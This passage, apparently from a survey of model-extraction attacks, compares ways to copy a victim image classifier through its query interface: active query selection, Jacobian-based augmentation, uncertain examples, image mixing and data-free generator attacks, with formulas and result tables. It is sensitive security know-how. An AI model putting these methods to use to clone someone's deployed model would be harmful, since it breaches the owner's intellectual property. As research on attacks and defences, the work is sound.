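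These savings require the victim to be a linear separator, the attacker to know this, and every answer to be correct. If the attacker can only choose among samples drawn from the data, the savings also depend on the data's shape, and the known guarantee covers log-concave distributions, such as a single bell curve. The two columns measure error differently. For random samples, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the data that the copy mislabels, while in the experiment it is the distance between the true $w$ and the copied one. On data spread evenly in all directions, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, and a distance of 0.0001 means that the models disagree on about 0.003% of inputs. On other data, the measures can differ by much more.

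### When choosing gains little

In the first row of the table, at an error of 0.1, choosing the queries cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about three. Retraining an image classifier often can't get the error much lower than that. Savings of a hundredfold or more appear only at smaller errors, which attacks on neural networks rarely reach.

Choosing queries also fails when a class is rare and the attacker has no example of it. If a victim labels one input in 1,000 "stop" and everything else "other", every answer is "other" until the attacker finds a "stop" input. Those answers give almost no hint of where to look, so the search takes on the order of 1,000 queries however well the attacker plans it. The linear separators above avoid this problem because their boundary passes through the origin, which gives each class exactly half of all directions. A seed set with one real sample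 per class also solves it.

Much of the advantage disappears if no separator fits the answers perfectly. Suppose that even the best one gets a share $\nu$ of the labels wrong, and the attacker will accept an error of $\nu + \varepsilon$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote bounds from learning theory for this case. Again leaving out logarithmic factors, random samples need about

$$\frac{\nu+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\,d$$

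labels, and on the least favourable data no method of choosing can manage with fewer than about

$$\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,d.$$

With $d = 64$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to 70,400 and 6,400. Choosing the queries may still save a factor of 11, but both numbers now grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples them. In model stealing, this can happen even if the victim's labels contain no random errors, because a substitute of the wrong form can't reproduce the victim's boundary exactly.

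Results for curved boundaries are mixed. Chandrasekaran and colleagues attacked kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. Their attacker generated a batch of random inputs, used the current substitute to find the one nearest its boundary, and sent only that one to the victim. This needed between 5 and 224 times fewer queries than the adaptive retraining of Tramèr and colleagues, which used several queries for each line search. For decision trees, their attack was about as efficient as earlier ones but did not need the extra information those had required from the service. Tramèr and colleagues had found that choosing queries near the boundary gained little on small neural networks.

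### The price of noisy answers

Some services might return wrong labels now and then, perhaps on purpose. Pei and colleagues prove a theorem about what this costs the attacker. Suppose a learner needs $q$ correct answers to get its error below $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Let $\phi$ be the highest probability, over all inputs, that an answer is wrong. If $\phi$ is below one half, an attacker who receives the noisy answers can reach the same error with a probability of at least $1-2\delta$, using

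$$Q = \frac{8}{(1-2\phi)^2}\; q\,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already proved the same formula for any query-synthesis attack.

The proof relies on repetition. The attacker sends each of the $q$ inputs $R$ times and takes the majority answer. By a standard inequality for sums of independent events, the majority is wrong for a given input with a probability of at most

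$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{R\,(1-2\phi)^2}{8}\right).$$

The probability that at least one of the $q$ majorities is wrong is at most $q$ times this. Setting the product equal to $\delta$ and solving for $R$ gives the factor by which noise multiplies the number of queries.

For an error rate of 0.1, $q = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first factor is $8/0.64 = 12.5$ and $\ln 20{,}000$ is about 9.9. The attacker therefore needs about 124,000 queries, or 124 repetitions of each input, and succeeds with at least 90% probability.

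The bound overestimates how many repetitions are needed. If one answer in ten is wrong, the probability that at least 8 of 15 answers are wrong is about 0.00003, which is below the required 0.05/1,000. So 15 repetitions are enough, and the attack needs 15,000 queries instead of 124,000. Better algorithms also avoid repeating every query a fixed number of times. With 40% of labels flipped, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a method that splits the problem into many low-dimensional ones. They copied the digit separator with 36,546 queries, about 40 times the 900 they needed without noise. The bound would give about 1.8 million queries for the same 900 with the same $\delta$.

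The theorem also doesn't determine $q$. It bounds the extra queries that an attacker with an efficient method needs because of noise, but nobody has a comparable bound on $q$ for the neural networks that Pei and colleagues attack. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why their attack needs fewer queries than others.

The proof requires an independent error each time the attacker repeats an input. An ordinary classifier always returns the same label for the same picture, so 124 repetitions give the same answer 124 times. If the service has no defence, this doesn't harm the attacker, because a faithful copy should reproduce the classifier's mistakes too. The answer then contains no noise, and $\phi$ is zero. Pei and colleagues justify their noise assumption partly by the service's wrong predictions, but these matter only to an attacker who wants correct labels rather than a faithful copy.

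If a defender changes some labels and always gives the same false answer to the same input, a majority vote can't remove the noise, and the theorem does not apply. The attacker can only hope that errors scattered over many different inputs average out in training.

The theorem also gives no useful guarantee when the noise concentrates near the boundary, because the formula grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches one half. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that draws a slightly different linear model for every query. These models agree far from the boundary, but very close to it either label is almost equally likely. The query-synthesis algorithms that had worked before, which choose queries near the boundary, failed to recover the model, while a simpler learner that did not adapt its queries to the answers succeeded.

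### Choosing from a pool of real images

In practice, many attackers collect a large pool of unlabeled public images instead of generating inputs, and they can send only a few of these images to the victim. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapts the usual attack loop to such a pool. The attacker reserves part of the query budget for a random validation set, sends a random first batch and uses the substitute model to select every later batch. Later papers test this approach under the name ActiveThief.

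Its simplest rule is *uncertainty selection*, which takes the pictures about which the substitute is least sure. A common measure is entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the substitute's probability for class $k$. Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely. A related rule uses DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters a model's label, and selects the pictures that need the least change. Both rules look for samples near the substitute's boundary.

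*K-centre selection* instead chooses pictures to cover the pool. It treats the pictures already labelled as centres, finds the picture furthest from its nearest centre, adds it to the centres and repeats. ActiveThief measures the distance between two pictures by comparing the probability vectors the substitute gives them.

The difference is clearest when the pool contains near-duplicates. Suppose the substitute gives the following probabilities of "stop", and the attacker can send three pictures in the next batch. The victim has already labelled two pictures, one with a probability of 0.02 and one with 0.98.

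| Picture | Probability of "stop" | Uncertainty selection | K-centre selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, road scene | 0.50 | chosen | chosen first |
| B, same scene a moment later | 0.51 | chosen | – |
| C, same scene again | 0.49 | chosen | – |
| D, sign in fog | 0.35 | – | chosen third |
| E, sign behind a branch | 0.70 | – | chosen second |
| F, sign at dusk | 0.90 | – | – |

Uncertainty selection scores each picture on its own, so similar pictures receive similar scores, and the near-copies of a top-ranked picture are usually near the top too. The victim's answer for one would probably apply to the others, but the attacker picks the whole batch before seeing any answers. Choosing one picture at a time and retraining after each answer, as in the attack on kernel support vector machines, would avoid these redundant queries. This is fast for a small classifier but very slow for a deep network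 with tens of thousands of queries.

After K-centre selection picks A, it skips B and C because their probabilities differ from A's by only 0.01. But distance between probabilities is a crude measure of similarity. A picture of a quite different scene that also scored 0.50 would count as a duplicate of A, even though querying it might give the substitute new information.

A similar problem affects attacks that generate their queries. When Pei and colleagues trained their generator on CIFAR-10 with the classification loss and a term that draws images towards the boundary, the substitute reached 23.1% accuracy. Replacing the boundary term with one that spreads the images apart raised accuracy to 40.8%.

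### Combining uncertainty, diversity and mismatch

In *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023), an attacker who receives only hard labels chooses queries from a public pool. The attacker first keeps the images or texts with the highest entropy, then picks a diverse subset of these, and finally keeps those on which the substitute and the victim are likely to disagree most. Since the attacker can't know the disagreement before querying the victim, this last step relies on labels already received.

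The criteria come from a definition of what a good copy is. Karmakar and Basu call two models *distributionally equivalent* if inputs and predicted labels have the same joint distribution under both models, whatever distribution the inputs come from. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a given distribution of queries, they show that after the best possible training this gap is at most the minimum of

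$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(v(x), s(x))\big] - H(s(x))$$

over all the substitutes the attacker could train. Here $\ell$ is the loss between the victim's answer and the substitute's, and $H$ is the entropy of the substitute's predictions. They also show that $-J$, at its maximum, is a lower bound on the information that the best copy shares with the victim. A small $J$ is therefore good on both counts, and the attacker can lower it by reducing the mismatch in training and by choosing queries with high entropy.

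Marich used between about 1,000 and 8,500 queries, and its substitutes reached roughly 60% to 95% of the victims' accuracy. This range is wide partly because the victims varied from logistic regression to image networks and a language model. The substitutes' predictions were two to four times closer to the victim's distribution than those of substitutes trained with other selection methods. Tests that used Marich's substitutes to infer whether a record had been in the victim's training data were right 84% to 96% of the time. Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with entropy and k-centre selection, among others, but not with the original form of ActiveThief, because it needs the victim's probabilities.

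Jindal and colleagues address a different weakness of uncertainty selection. Early in an attack, a single substitute has been trained on few answers, and its uncertainty may reflect its own limits more than the difficulty of the picture. They therefore train five networks of different designs on the same answers. One version averages the five probability vectors and selects the pictures with the highest entropy. The other uses the entropy of the networks' votes. If four networks predict "ship" and one predicts "truck", the vote shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and their entropy is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if each predicted a different class.

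The victims were four ResNet-34 models, trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (objects) and CUBS-200 (bird species). They returned only hard labels. The query pool contained 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Of the 30,000 queries, 3,000 were used for validation and the rest were split into ten rounds of 2,700, with the first round chosen at random. The table gives the fidelity in percent.

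| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 36.9 |
| ActiveThief, entropy | 75.3 | 40.8 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ActiveThief, k-centre | 75.7 | 42.8 | 61.2 | 37.7 |
| Five networks, average entropy | 83.0 | 49.9 | 64.9 | 41.7 |
| Five networks, average entropy and k-centre | 82.6 | 50.4 | 69.7 | 50.2 |
| Five networks, votes | 83.8 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 36.5 |

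Pure entropy selection did worse than random selection on all four datasets, by up to five points. K-centre selection made up most of this loss but hardly beat random selection. One likely reason entropy selection did poorly is that it picked near-duplicates. Another is that the most uncertain ImageNet pictures may belong to none of the victim's classes, which would make the victim's hard labels for them close to arbitrary.

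The five networks did much better, but the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the selection. The final substitute is a majority vote of all five, and such votes usually beat a single network on the same data. The table has no results for five networks trained on randomly selected pictures, which are needed to separate the two effects.

The effect of diversity is easier to isolate, because both versions with average entropy use five networks. Adding k-centre selection changed fidelity by less than a point on the two CIFAR datasets, but raised it by about 5 points on Caltech-256 and 8 on CUBS-200. The latter two datasets have 200 or more classes, so 27,000 training queries average at most 135 per class, and a batch of similar pictures probably leaves more classes uncovered.

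Selecting pictures by the five networks' votes worked well on three datasets but no better than random selection on the bird dataset. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so the method sorts 1.2 million ImageNet pictures into seven levels of disagreement. Most of these pictures show no bird, and the networks may disagree completely about very many of them. If so, the top level would be so large that picking from it is nearly random.

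Jindal and colleagues also tried to add labels without more queries. After the last round, they took images from the rest of the pool that all five networks labelled identically with over 90% confidence, and whose labels mostly stayed the same when the image was flipped horizontally. They then trained the networks on these labels too. In the version that used average entropy, fidelity rose by 0.5 to 1.9 points on three datasets and fell by 1.9 points on Caltech-256. Labels that all five networks can already predict add little information, and some of them are wrong.

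*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) also compares ActiveThief's strategies with random selection. No strategy is best in every test. On Fashion-MNIST the strategies often clearly beat random selection, but elsewhere random selection is often within a few points of the best strategy and sometimes beats them all.

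## Augmenting a small seed set by perturbing and mixing samples

An attacker with no pool of public images and only ten pictures per class has to make the remaining queries out of those ten. Most published methods alter each picture slightly, using the current substitute to decide how.

### Jacobian-based augmentation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They wanted a substitute classifier for making adversarial examples, so they needed queries near the boundary. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues describe the method in *PRADA* (2018) as the usual attack loop, starting from the seed set. In each round, the attacker makes one altered copy $x'$ of every labelled sample $x$, gets the victim's labels for the copies and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. To alter the samples, the attacker uses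 the substitute's Jacobian, since the victim's can't be computed without access to the model. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that gives, for each class and pixel, how much the class's output changes when the pixel changes slightly.

The alteration uses the substitute's loss for the label $v(x)$ that the victim gave:

$$x' = x + \lambda\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, v(x))\big), \qquad L(x,c) = -\ln q_c(x).$$

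Here $q_c(x)$ is again the substitute's probability for class $c$. Raising the loss lowers that probability, so the copy moves towards the point where the substitute would change its label. Adding the gradient of the probability instead would push the copy deeper into its class. The sign function discards the size of each derivative, so every pixel with a non-zero derivative changes by $\lambda$. Papernot and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 25.5/255, a tenth of the range from black to white. The fast gradient sign method, a standard way to make adversarial examples, uses the same calculation.

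The toy road-sign victim has the boundary $2x_1 + x_2 = 4$. Suppose the substitute has so far learned $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$. For the seed (3, 2), which the victim labels "stop", both derivatives of the loss are negative, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the copy is (2.5, 1.5). Both models label this copy "stop", so the query exposes no mistake. If retraining barely changes the substitute, the next copy is (2, 1). The substitute labels it "other" and the victim labels it "stop", so the attacker has found a point in the region where the two models disagree.

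Each round doubles the set, so $n_0$ seeds become

$$n_\rho = n_0\cdot 2^{\rho}$$

samples after $\rho$ rounds. With 100 seeds, this gives 200 samples after one round, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten, of which only 0.1% are real. Half of all the queries go out in the last round, and their answers can no longer guide the choice of any query. Papernot and colleagues also proposed a version that queries a random part of each new batch and throws the rest away, which slows the growth.

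The number of samples overstates how much the attacker learns, because the copies can coincide. In the toy example, the second round steps from the seed (3, 2) again, which produces (2.5, 1.5) a second time as long as the substitute's two weights stay positive. A third step reaches (1.5, 0.5), which the victim labels "other", so the next step returns to (2, 1). After ten rounds, the seed and its descendants total 1,024 samples at only four different points.

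Images have thousands of pixels, and retraining changes some of their signs, so exact duplicates are rarer. But Juuti and colleagues saw the same overlap when they ran the method on two-dimensional data with three classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the substitute's agreement with the victim on random inputs stopped rising after the sixth round, at 6,400 samples, although the attack continued to 102,400. They suspect that overlap explains this result too.

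### Changing the direction of the step

Juuti and colleagues tried three changes that make the copies more varied.

With *random targets*, the attacker picks another class $t$ at random and steps towards it by lowering the loss for that class:

$$x' = x - \lambda\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, t)\big).$$

The original rule tends to move a sample towards the nearest other class, so most copies of a "3" might move towards "8". Choosing targets at random moves some of them towards "1" or "7" instead. One sample can also have several copies per round. Juuti and colleagues let the set grow fourfold each round, so 100 seeds become 102,400 samples after five rounds.

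With *iterated steps*, the attacker splits the perturbation into many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each. A single large step would change a pixel by the full $\lambda$, but a pixel whose derivative is positive in seven of ten small steps and negative in three changes by only 0.4$\lambda$. Iteration therefore lets some pixels change more than others.

For *random colour changes*, the attacker raises or lowers the red, green and blue values of the whole picture, choosing the direction at random for each colour. This method doesn't use the substitute. For a given $\lambda$, a colour picture has eight such variants, but a grey one has only a brighter and a darker version, so several copies of the same digit image will include duplicates.

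The comparison used MNIST and GTSRB, a set of German road-sign photographs in 43 classes. The victims returned only labels and had about 98% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on GTSRB. The attacker had ten seeds per class and used about 102,400 queries for MNIST and 110,000 for GTSRB. Agreement here differs slightly from the fidelity defined earlier because it is averaged over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. Targeted transfer is stricter than ordinary transferability because it counts an adversarial example only if the victim gives it the specific wrong class the attacker wanted. All figures are percentages.

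| Training and queries | Digits, agreement | Digits, targeted transfer | Signs, agreement | Signs, targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned training, seeds only | 82.9 | 6.5 | 32.0 | 16.9 |
| Original training, Jacobian steps | 95.1 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| Tuned training, Jacobian steps | 96.0 | 28.3 | 39.6 | 59.3 |
| – iterated | 95.9 | 27.7 | 45.2 | 51.8 |
| – random targets | 96.8 | 32.9 | 26.1 | 59.5 |
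| – random targets, iterated | 96.7 | 32.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| – random targets, iterated, larger steps | 97.9 | 39.3 | 47.6 | 84.8 |
| Tuned training, random colour | 88.9 | 6.4 | 63.9 | 9.5 |

The best augmentation depends on the attacker's goal. For agreement with the victim on road signs, random colour changes worked far better than the other methods. Juuti and colleagues suggest that the photographs differ greatly in contrast, so recoloured seeds cover more of the images the victim was built for. The recoloured copies did not help with adversarial examples, since a change of lighting reveals little about which alterations turn one sign into another. On the digits, over 100,000 queries with recoloured images left the targeted transfer rate the same as with the seeds alone, and on the signs, such queries lowered it.

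On the signs, random targets with iterated steps gave the best targeted transfer, and larger steps improved it further. Random targets alone lowered agreement by 13.5 points and iteration alone lowered targeted transfer by 7.5 points, but combining them raised both measures. Untargeted transfer reached 100% on the signs with every gradient method, so it couldn't be used to rank them. On the digits, it rose from 77.0% with plain Jacobian steps to 82.6% with iterated random targets, and fell to 27.0% with random colour.

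How the attacker trained the substitute mattered at least as much as how they generated the synthetic samples. Papernot and colleagues used a fixed learning rate and ten passes over the data in each round. Juuti and colleagues instead chose their settings by testing them on held-out seeds. With the same Jacobian steps, this raised targeted transfer by about 18 points on both datasets. On the signs, the original settings with 110,000 queries gave lower agreement than the tuned settings with 430 seeds and no synthetic queries. When a paper changes the augmentation method and the training settings together, readers can therefore easily credit the augmentation with gains that came from the settings.

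With 50 real pictures per class as seeds instead of ten, and no synthetic queries, agreement in the same experiment reached 93% on the digits and 47% on the signs. For the signs, roughly 1,700 more photographs gave about as much agreement as 110,000 queries with random targets and large steps. But the extra photographs brought targeted transfer to only 25%, compared with 84.8% for the synthetic queries. This fits the earlier argument that queries near the boundary matter most for adversarial examples.

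### When the substitute's boundary is wrong

All the gradient methods aim at the substitute's boundary because the attacker can't see the victim's. This is a weakness because the two boundaries may be far apart at first.

The problem is plainest for methods that aim precisely. DeepFool, which served above to rank pictures in a pool, can also make new ones. For a two-class linear substitute with log-odds $w\cdot x + b$, the smallest change that reaches its boundary is

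$$r = -\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

For a neural network, the algorithm treats the model as linear around the current picture, takes this step and repeats until the label changes. In the toy example, it moves the seed (3, 2) to (2.6, 1.2), exactly on the substitute's line. The victim still gives this point a "stop" probability of 0.92, so the query is far from the boundary the attacker wants to copy.

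Such a query is still useful. The victim's confident "stop" shows that the substitute's boundary is too close to the seed, and retraining will push it back. But getting near the victim's boundary takes more rounds, and an attacker who makes all the copies in advance never gets this correction. The gains from such minimal steps have been modest in practice. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) applied DeepFool augmentation to generated images, and fidelity changed by between −3.8 and +3.0 points.

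*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker a better starting point, a network already trained on a large public image collection. The attacker retrains its last layers for the victim's task, then uses several algorithms to make adversarial examples on it. FeatureFool, the new algorithm, uses the network's internal representation of a picture as well as its output to find pictures that get low confidence. Yu and colleagues use several algorithms because uncertain samples chosen from a pool tend to be too similar, a problem that K-centre selection also addresses.

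Yu and colleagues say that the resulting images lie approximately on the victim's boundary. But when Li, Xu and colleagues tested CloudLeak in *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, a substitute trained on its examples behaved almost like one trained on unaltered pictures. They argue that examples made in advance transfer poorly to the victim, which treats them as ordinary images. However, their victim was a hard case because its owner had trained it on adversarial examples so that small alterations would not change its label. This training moves the boundary away from the kind of picture that CloudLeak produces.

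### Uncertain examples

Li and colleagues wanted to copy this resistance as well as the labels. Their attack, BEST, looks for pictures that leave the substitute undecided between all classes at once. They call an input $\delta$-uncertain if

$$\max_k q_k(x) - \min_k q_k(x) \le \delta.$$

This is a stricter condition than lying on the boundary. With three classes, an input with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 is on the substitute's boundary, but its $\delta$ is 0.5. An input with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has a $\delta$ of 0.01 and lies close to the junction where all three regions meet. If the victim's probabilities are also nearly equal there, it could assign any of the three labels.

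To make such an input, the attacker adds random noise to a real picture and then takes small gradient steps that move the substitute's probabilities toward an even split. The steps may not change any pixel by more than a fixed limit. The attacker sends the result to the victim, trains the substitute on the returned label and repeats this with the next batch, so later examples follow the corrected boundary. The victim only has to return hard labels.

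For CIFAR-10, the attacker had 5,000 pictures from the test set, far more than the hundred seeds in the earlier experiments. Another 5,000 were used for evaluation. The table shows the results, in percent, at the end of the attack. "Robust accuracy" is the share of test pictures that the substitute still labels correctly under a standard set of attacks that alter the pictures.

| Queries | Fidelity | Robust accuracy |
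|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Jacobian-based augmentation | 71.4 | 12.1 |
| BEST | 82.3 | 29.1 |
| BEST without flips, crops and similar changes | 77.9 | 18.5 |

Jacobian steps improved robustness somewhat but lowered fidelity by ten points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to adversarial examples, because the substitute can learn to be highly confident about them, which makes it overfit and perform worse on normal pictures. Uncertain examples avoided this drop, but they improved fidelity by less than a point over unaltered pictures. Their advantage is also in how the substitute behaves near the boundary.

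The last row shows the effect of leaving out ordinary data augmentation, which the full version of BEST applies to each picture before searching for an uncertain version of it. Without this step, robust accuracy fell by more than ten points. BEST's lead over the Jacobian method shrank from 17 points to about six, so the variety of the starting pictures contributed a great deal to its performance.

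### Mixing two samples

An attacker can also combine two pictures pixel by pixel:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \alpha x_a + (1-\alpha)x_b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In ordinary training, people who blend two images often mix their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 60% "stop" and 40% "speed limit" gets the label (0.6, 0.4). An attacker who wants a faithful copy instead queries the victim model for the blend's label, because the model's output may not change evenly from one image to the other.

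Mixing has one clear advantage over gradient steps. If the victim gives $x_a$ and $x_b$ different labels, the line between them must cross the victim's boundary, however poor the substitute is. For the seeds (3, 2) and (0, 1) of the toy victim, the log-odds are 4 and −3, and the crossing lies at $\alpha = 3/7$, or roughly (1.29, 1.43). Mixing also has more material to work with, since a hundred seeds in ten equal classes give 4,500 pairs with different labels, while one Jacobian round gives 100 copies.

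The crossing need not be halfway, as this example shows, and the boundary need not separate the two seeds' classes. In the three-class example from the first section, with raw scores $x_1$, $x_2$ and 0, the input (1, −3) belongs to class 1 and (−3, 1) to class 2, but their midpoint, (−1, −1), belongs to class 3. This can help the attacker find a region that contains neither seed, but it also makes a blend's label hard to guess.

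Even when a line between two inputs is certain to cross the decision boundary, the crossing is of little use if it lies far from real data. The line searches of Tramèr and colleagues also look for boundary points between two inputs, but they start from random noise. Juuti and colleagues gave this attack 102,400 queries against the digit classifier, along with the victim's probabilities. The resulting substitute agreed with the victim on random inputs more than any other substitute they tested, but its agreement on real digits was 6.3%. Blends of two real digits are closer to the data than noise is, though an equal blend still looks like two digits superimposed.

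Mixing can also improve public images unrelated to the victim's task. Oliynyk and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and one that merges such images in pairs reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with the victim's 90.5%. They estimate that it needed more than a million queries, so merging did not make this attack efficient.

### Copies that stay too close or drift too far

A picture altered by one small step is still the same digit in the same handwriting. Altering ten pictures of sevens this way adds no new ways of writing a seven, which is probably why a few more real pictures raised agreement so much in the experiment above. Repeated steps move a picture further from the seed, but not necessarily towards other real digits. With $\lambda$ at a tenth of the pixel range, ten steps in the same direction turn a black pixel white.

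Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, looked for the strongest attack on an unprotected digit classifier that returned probabilities for up to 50,000 queries. Training on real digits with small random shifts produced better copies than Jacobian-based augmentation, whatever the number of real digits. With 300 real digits, a copy trained this way agreed with the victim 97% of the time. Many of the Jacobian-augmented samples were adversarial examples for the victim, which mislabelled them, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the copy learned wrong classifications from them.

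This explanation fits accuracy better than fidelity, which also counts matching the victim's mistakes. But the Jacobian attack also had lower agreement with the victim, perhaps because the substitute was trained on strange images unlike any in a test set of real digits. Whatever the reason, shifted copies of the seeds are an easy baseline to run, and a paper that compares gradient methods only with one another can't show that any of them beats it.

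### The methods against spiking networks

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, reran four of these methods under current conditions. They attacked both an ordinary network and a spiking one, whose neurons exchange short pulses over a series of time steps. Their spiking network turns each pixel into pulses at random, with brighter pixels producing more, so the same picture can get different labels on different queries.

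The attacker started with ten seeds per class and could make up to 102,400 queries, each returning only a hard label. The seeds could include pictures from the victim's training set, which if anything helps the attack. The substitute was always an ordinary network. The table gives fidelity in percent, averaged over three runs, for the ordinary victim and then the spiking victim.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
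|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian steps | 96.1 / 90.3 | 77.5 / 77.8 | 24.4 / 26.9 |
| Iterated steps | 87.0 / 90.9 | 78.7 / 77.1 | 22.6 / 28.9 |
| Random targets, iterated | 98.4 / 91.3 | 80.7 / 79.2 | 24.9 / 38.2 |
| Random colour or brightness | 83.4 / 88.1 | 72.8 / 73.5 | 30.7 / 35.4 |

Random targets with iterated steps were again the best choice for greyscale images. They also led clearly in targeted transfer to the ordinary victim, with 50.3% on MNIST against 11.4% for Jacobian steps. Part of their lead may come from step size, since larger steps had already helped on MNIST in the 2018 experiments. The limit on the total change was 64/255 for random targets and 8/255 for plain iterated steps, while a Jacobian step was 25.5/255.

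Every method failed on CIFAR-10. The best fidelity against the ordinary victim was 30.7%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The number of queries that was enough to nearly copy a digit classifier is of little use to an attacker who starts with 100 small colour photographs. The attackers who chose from a pool of ImageNet pictures did far better with fewer queries, although they also had pre-trained substitutes.

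On CIFAR-10, the substitute trained with Jacobian steps agreed with the ordinary victim on 65.4% of random noise images but only 24.4% of test images. Noise may be easy to match if the victim gives most of it the same label, as Lee and colleagues saw on digits. With random colour changes, agreement was higher on test images (30.7%) than on noise (14.6%).

Moshruba and Parsa also recorded fidelity during the attack on the ordinary MNIST classifier. It was about 72% with the 100 seeds alone and 89.8% after three rounds of Jacobian steps, which brought the number of queries to 800. The remaining 101,600 queries added 6.5 points, so an attacker who needs only a rough copy could have stopped after less than 1% of the total.

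The spiking victim mainly resisted adversarial examples. On MNIST, targeted transfer with random targets dropped from 50.3% on the ordinary network to 15.4%, and with Jacobian steps from 11.4% to 1.9%. Most of the drop came from the random pulses, not from a boundary that is harder to copy. Moshruba and Parsa sent each input five times and kept the most frequent label, which left the attacker with at most 20,480 different inputs. Targeted transfer with Jacobian steps rose to 12.0%, about the level of the ordinary network. Repetition works because the victim draws new pulses each time, so its errors are independent. Fidelity on test digits stayed at about 90%, six points below the ordinary network. Label noise can't explain that gap, because the spiking network gives real digits the same label 99.7% of the time. Moshruba and Parsa do not identify the cause.

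## Generating queries without any real data

No augmentation method came close to copying a CIFAR-10 classifier from a hundred seed colour photographs and about 100,000 queries. Attackers with no photographs have done much better, mostly by sending many more queries. They train a generator during the attack so that it keeps producing images the substitute gets wrong.

### The game between generator and substitute

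Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, set up this training as a game between the two networks. Later papers call their attack DFME. Write $f_k(x)$ for the victim's raw score for class $k$ and $g_k(x)$ for the substitute's. The disagreement between the models on an image $x$ is

$$L(x) = \sum_k \lvert f_k(x) - g_k(x)\rvert.$$

If $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, the game is

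$$\min_{\text{substitute}}\ \max_{\text{generator}}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(G(z))\big].$$

The attacker trains the substitute to reduce the disagreement and the generator to increase it. The generator therefore learns to produce images on which the substitute is badly wrong, and the substitute is trained on these next. In DFME, each generator update is followed by five substitute updates, all on batches of 256 images.

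The game comes from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large model trains a smaller copy of it. Unlike the owner, an attacker can't look inside the model being copied. The attacker can still update the substitute, which requires only the victim's answers. Updating the generator is harder, because changing its weights changes the image, which affects both the victim's scores and the substitute's. The attacker therefore needs the victim's gradient, which describes how its scores change with each pixel.

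Suppose each image is a single number, and at $x = 1$ the victim's score is 3 and the substitute's is 1. The attacker can compute that the substitute's score rises by 1 per unit of $x$. Increasing $x$ widens the disagreement if the victim's score rises by 3 per unit, but narrows it if the victim's score stays flat. To find how fast the victim's score rises, the attacker queries the victim again at $x = 1.001$. An answer of 3.003 means the slope is 3.

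A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so measuring each slope separately would take 3,072 extra queries per image. That is almost 790,000 queries for one batch, and a query budget of 20 million would run out after about 25 generator updates. DFME instead estimates the gradient by forward differences along $m$ random directions $u_i$:

$$\hat\nabla L(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{L(x+\epsilon u_i)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i.$$

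Here $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\epsilon$ is a small step, 0.001 in the experiments. The estimate takes $m+1$ queries per image. The attacker needs this estimate only for the image, because they own the generator and can compute exactly how its weights affect the image.

Each extra direction leaves fewer queries for training the substitute. With five substitute updates per generator update, the substitute's share of the query budget is

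$$\frac{5}{5+(m+1)},$$

or 71% with one direction and 31% with ten. Truong and colleagues found that one direction was enough, which is surprising, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient (the cosine of the angle averages about 0.014). The measurement does at least show whether to step forwards or backwards along that direction. When Truong and colleagues reversed the step at random half of the time, the substitute's accuracy never rose above 20%. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one or three directions, and between 13.8 and 20 million with five or more.

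The loss uses raw scores, but services usually return probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the raw score minus a constant that is the same for all classes. Subtracting the average logarithm therefore recovers the raw scores if they average zero, as they almost exactly did for the tested victims. For example, raw scores of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Their logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and subtracting the average of −2.14 gives back 2, 0 and −2. Without this correction, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 73.2%. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual choice in distillation, as the loss instead gave 76.7%. The gradients of that divergence shrink as the substitute approaches the victim, so the generator has little to learn from.

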